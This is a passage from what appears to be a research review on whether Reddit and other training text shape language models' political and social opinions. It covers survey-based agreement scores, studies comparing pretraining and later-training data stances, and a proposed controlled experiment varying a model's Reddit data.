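| Experiment | Model size, in parameters | Text that differed | What varied |
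|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | About 125 million (RoBERTa) | 33 to 47 million tokens per Reddit collection | Political slant |
| Longpre and colleagues, "Social" group | 1.5 billion | About 1% of the Pile | Amount of mixed conversation |
| *DataDecide* | Up to 1 billion | Dolma's Reddit portion | Amount of Reddit text |
| Xing and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | 1.2 million tokens of tweets | Popularity and quality |
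| *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* | 1.7 to 14 billion | First-person reactions | Beliefs |
| Waight and colleagues | 13 billion | 6,400 articles for the result above | Source of news |

### Scoring a model against a survey

Other researchers start from a finished model's answers and check which people give similar ones. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65.

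A survey question has several possible answers, and a group's members divide among them. A model also assigns a probability to each answer. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of percentages into the other. Moving all the answers one step along the scale, for example from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", counts as a distance of 1. For a question with *N* answers, the agreement is

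1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

and the final score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means identical percentages. In this invented example, a group and three models answer a question about how much they trust scientists:

| Answer | Group | Opinionated model | Undecided model | Certain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 70% | 25% | 100% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
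| Not much | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Not at all | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Distance from the group | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Agreement | – | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

To match the opinionated model, 10 percent of the group must move up one step, another 10 percent two steps and another 10 percent three steps. The distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the agreement is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80.

The undecided model, which may not have understood the question, scores highest, while the certain model scores lowest even though it picks the group's most common answer. A high score can therefore reflect a similar spread of answers rather than similar views.

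This matters for the results, because later training tends to make models more certain. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had such training, typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to one answer. The table compares it with davinci, a base model, meaning one that has only had pretraining:

| US group | Agreement with davinci | Agreement with text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
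| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while the later model's were closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other base models, possibly because they were all trained on similar snapshots of the internet. The two models in the table may also have had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later training.

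All nine models' survey answers poorly matched those of people aged 65 and over. This could be because few older people use Reddit, so the training text may include little of their writing. It could also be because almost none of the people OpenAI hired to rate answers for an earlier model were over 65. The survey scores don't show whether either gap contributed to the mismatch, or which contributed more.

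Newer tests have the same limitation. *Large Means Left* (2025) compares open models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voter guide. All the models leaned left, the larger ones more strongly. A difference between two models could therefore come from their size rather than their training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds differences by region and language, but a developer's region affects the training text, the supported languages and the moderation rules all at once.

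Surveys may also be a poor guide to how models handle online discussion. *MindVote* (2025) tests how well models predict the results of social media polls. Models trained on formal survey data did poorly on these polls, and their predictions got much worse without information about the community. A model could therefore match a national survey and still misjudge opinion in a particular subreddit.

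None of these opinion tests measures how well a model understands dialect. Their questions are in standard English and the model answers with a letter or a choice from a list, so it can score well without understanding African American English. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* notes that internet text doesn't represent all varieties of a language. It recommends training models on more realistic text where possible, and cites research that alters the training text to see how models learn grammar. Researchers could study dialects the same way, by adding or removing threads written in a dialect and measuring the model's perplexity on new threads in that dialect.

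### Whether later training outweighs the source text

After learning from web text, models are trained further on example answers and people's preferences between answers. If this later training determines a model's opinions, a gap in the web text would matter less. Open models offer the best evidence on this because researchers can examine their training text at each stage.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents used to train three open models and classified their positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. They scored each dataset's stance on an issue as

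(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. With 60 for and 40 against, the score is 0.2. They then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides, 2,160 times each, with varied wording.

Models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before later training, and it was 0.96 after the first stage of that training, measured against that stage's data. Later training changed the strength of Olmo 3's stances but not their direction. According to Ceron and colleagues, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) also found a strong correlation on issues from US Supreme Court cases.

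The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Because the study covers only eight issues, the uncertainty range for the Olmo 3 base model's correlation runs from 0.62 to 0.99. The pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The study can't show that a model's view came from forums rather than from news sites or blogs.

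RefinedWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl, while the Pile combines 22 sources, yet the text in both leans the same way on all eight issues. A dataset's general political direction may therefore not depend much on its exact mix of sources. But neither dataset contains a bulk copy of Reddit's comments, and comparing them on eight broad issues would not reveal missing views on personal questions, such as how to treat a difficult parent.

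The data for later training is more one-sided than pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining datasets, compared with 6.3 in Olmo 3's example answers and 4.5 in its preference data. Political documents were rarer in the later data, at about 2.5 percent compared with 5.4 percent in pretraining. Still, stances were significantly stronger in the example answers than in the pretraining text on five of the eight issues.

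Later training can shift a model's politics even when its developers have a different goal. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examines reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. Reward models trained to score true statements higher also tended to score left-leaning statements higher. The tendency remained after the researchers removed explicitly political content from the training data, and differences in writing style explained little of it.

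However, later training doesn't erase all the effects of earlier training. Waight and colleagues gave their models standard English-language training after the Chinese articles, and the shift in Chinese answers remained. Xing and colleagues found that more instruction training and more pretraining on clean text repaired only part of the damage from popular tweets. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, even full training on task examples from the right year didn't compensate for pretraining text from the wrong year. But companies train their assistants much more extensively than these researchers trained their models, so they may remove more of the effect.

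The two sets of findings are compatible. Pretraining seems to set the direction of many views, and later training can make them stronger and more uniform, or change which groups the answers resemble. The effect of a small difference in the amount of Reddit text could disappear during later training, especially on questions where developers train the model to respond in a particular way. It might survive in areas they supervise less closely, such as what advice sounds normal or which jokes the model interprets correctly.

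Outsiders can't separate the effects of the two stages in the leading companies' models because they can't see the data for either. Older disclosures show how much pretraining mixes can differ. Longpre and colleagues report that forums, social media and other conversations made up half of the pretraining text for PaLM, a model Google introduced in 2022, but they list no such portion for GPT-3. A difference between the two models' opinions could come from that text, their sizes or many other choices.

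### The missing experiment

A direct test would pretrain several versions of one model on the same general web text and change only the Reddit portion:

| Version | Reddit portion |
|---|---|
| Crawled | Threads from Common Crawl's captures |
| Random | Threads drawn at random from Pushshift for the same months, with the same number of tokens |
| None | The same number of tokens from other web pages |

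Comparing the crawled and random versions would show the effect of how Common Crawl selects threads, and comparing the random version with the one without Reddit would show the effect of including any Reddit text. The researchers would have to train every version for the same number of steps and remove copies of the threads from the general web text.

Pushshift often copied comments before moderators removed them, so the researchers would have to exclude deleted comments from the random threads. Otherwise, the version trained on those threads might learn more insults. They would also have to run a second comparison that hides comments as Reddit's pages do.

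The effect of a realistic amount of Reddit text could be too small to detect. If a crawl of 3 billion pages has 150,000 Reddit threads, they make up one page in 20,000. The same share of a 100-billion-token training set would be 5 million tokens, while Dolma's Reddit share of almost 3 percent would be nearly 3 billion. The experiment should therefore include a second random version with that larger amount, to test what models lose when their developers rely on Common Crawl instead of adding Reddit in bulk.

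Each version would answer survey questions and social media polls, and predict unseen threads from large and small subreddits and in several dialects. The researchers would then give all versions identical later training and repeat the tests. If the versions differed before the later training but not after, that training would have removed the source text's effect. The researchers would also have to train each version several times with different random starting points. In Santurkar and colleagues' results, davinci's agreement with very conservative and very liberal people differed by only 0.004, so chance could easily hide or imitate an effect.

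Matched models of this kind are feasible. *It's All Training* (2026) trained two models with 600 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining data, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF files. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers until both received about 100 million tokens of later training, which added only 0.2 percent to the computation. Testing models this small before later training would therefore require another method, such as comparing the probabilities they give to opposing statements.

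Researchers could start with the existing *DataDecide* models trained on Dolma with and without Reddit. Testing both on survey statements would give a first estimate of whether Reddit text changes a model's opinions when it makes up 3 percent of the training data. The comparison would not show the effect of Common Crawl's selection of Reddit pages, because Dolma's Reddit text came from Pushshift.
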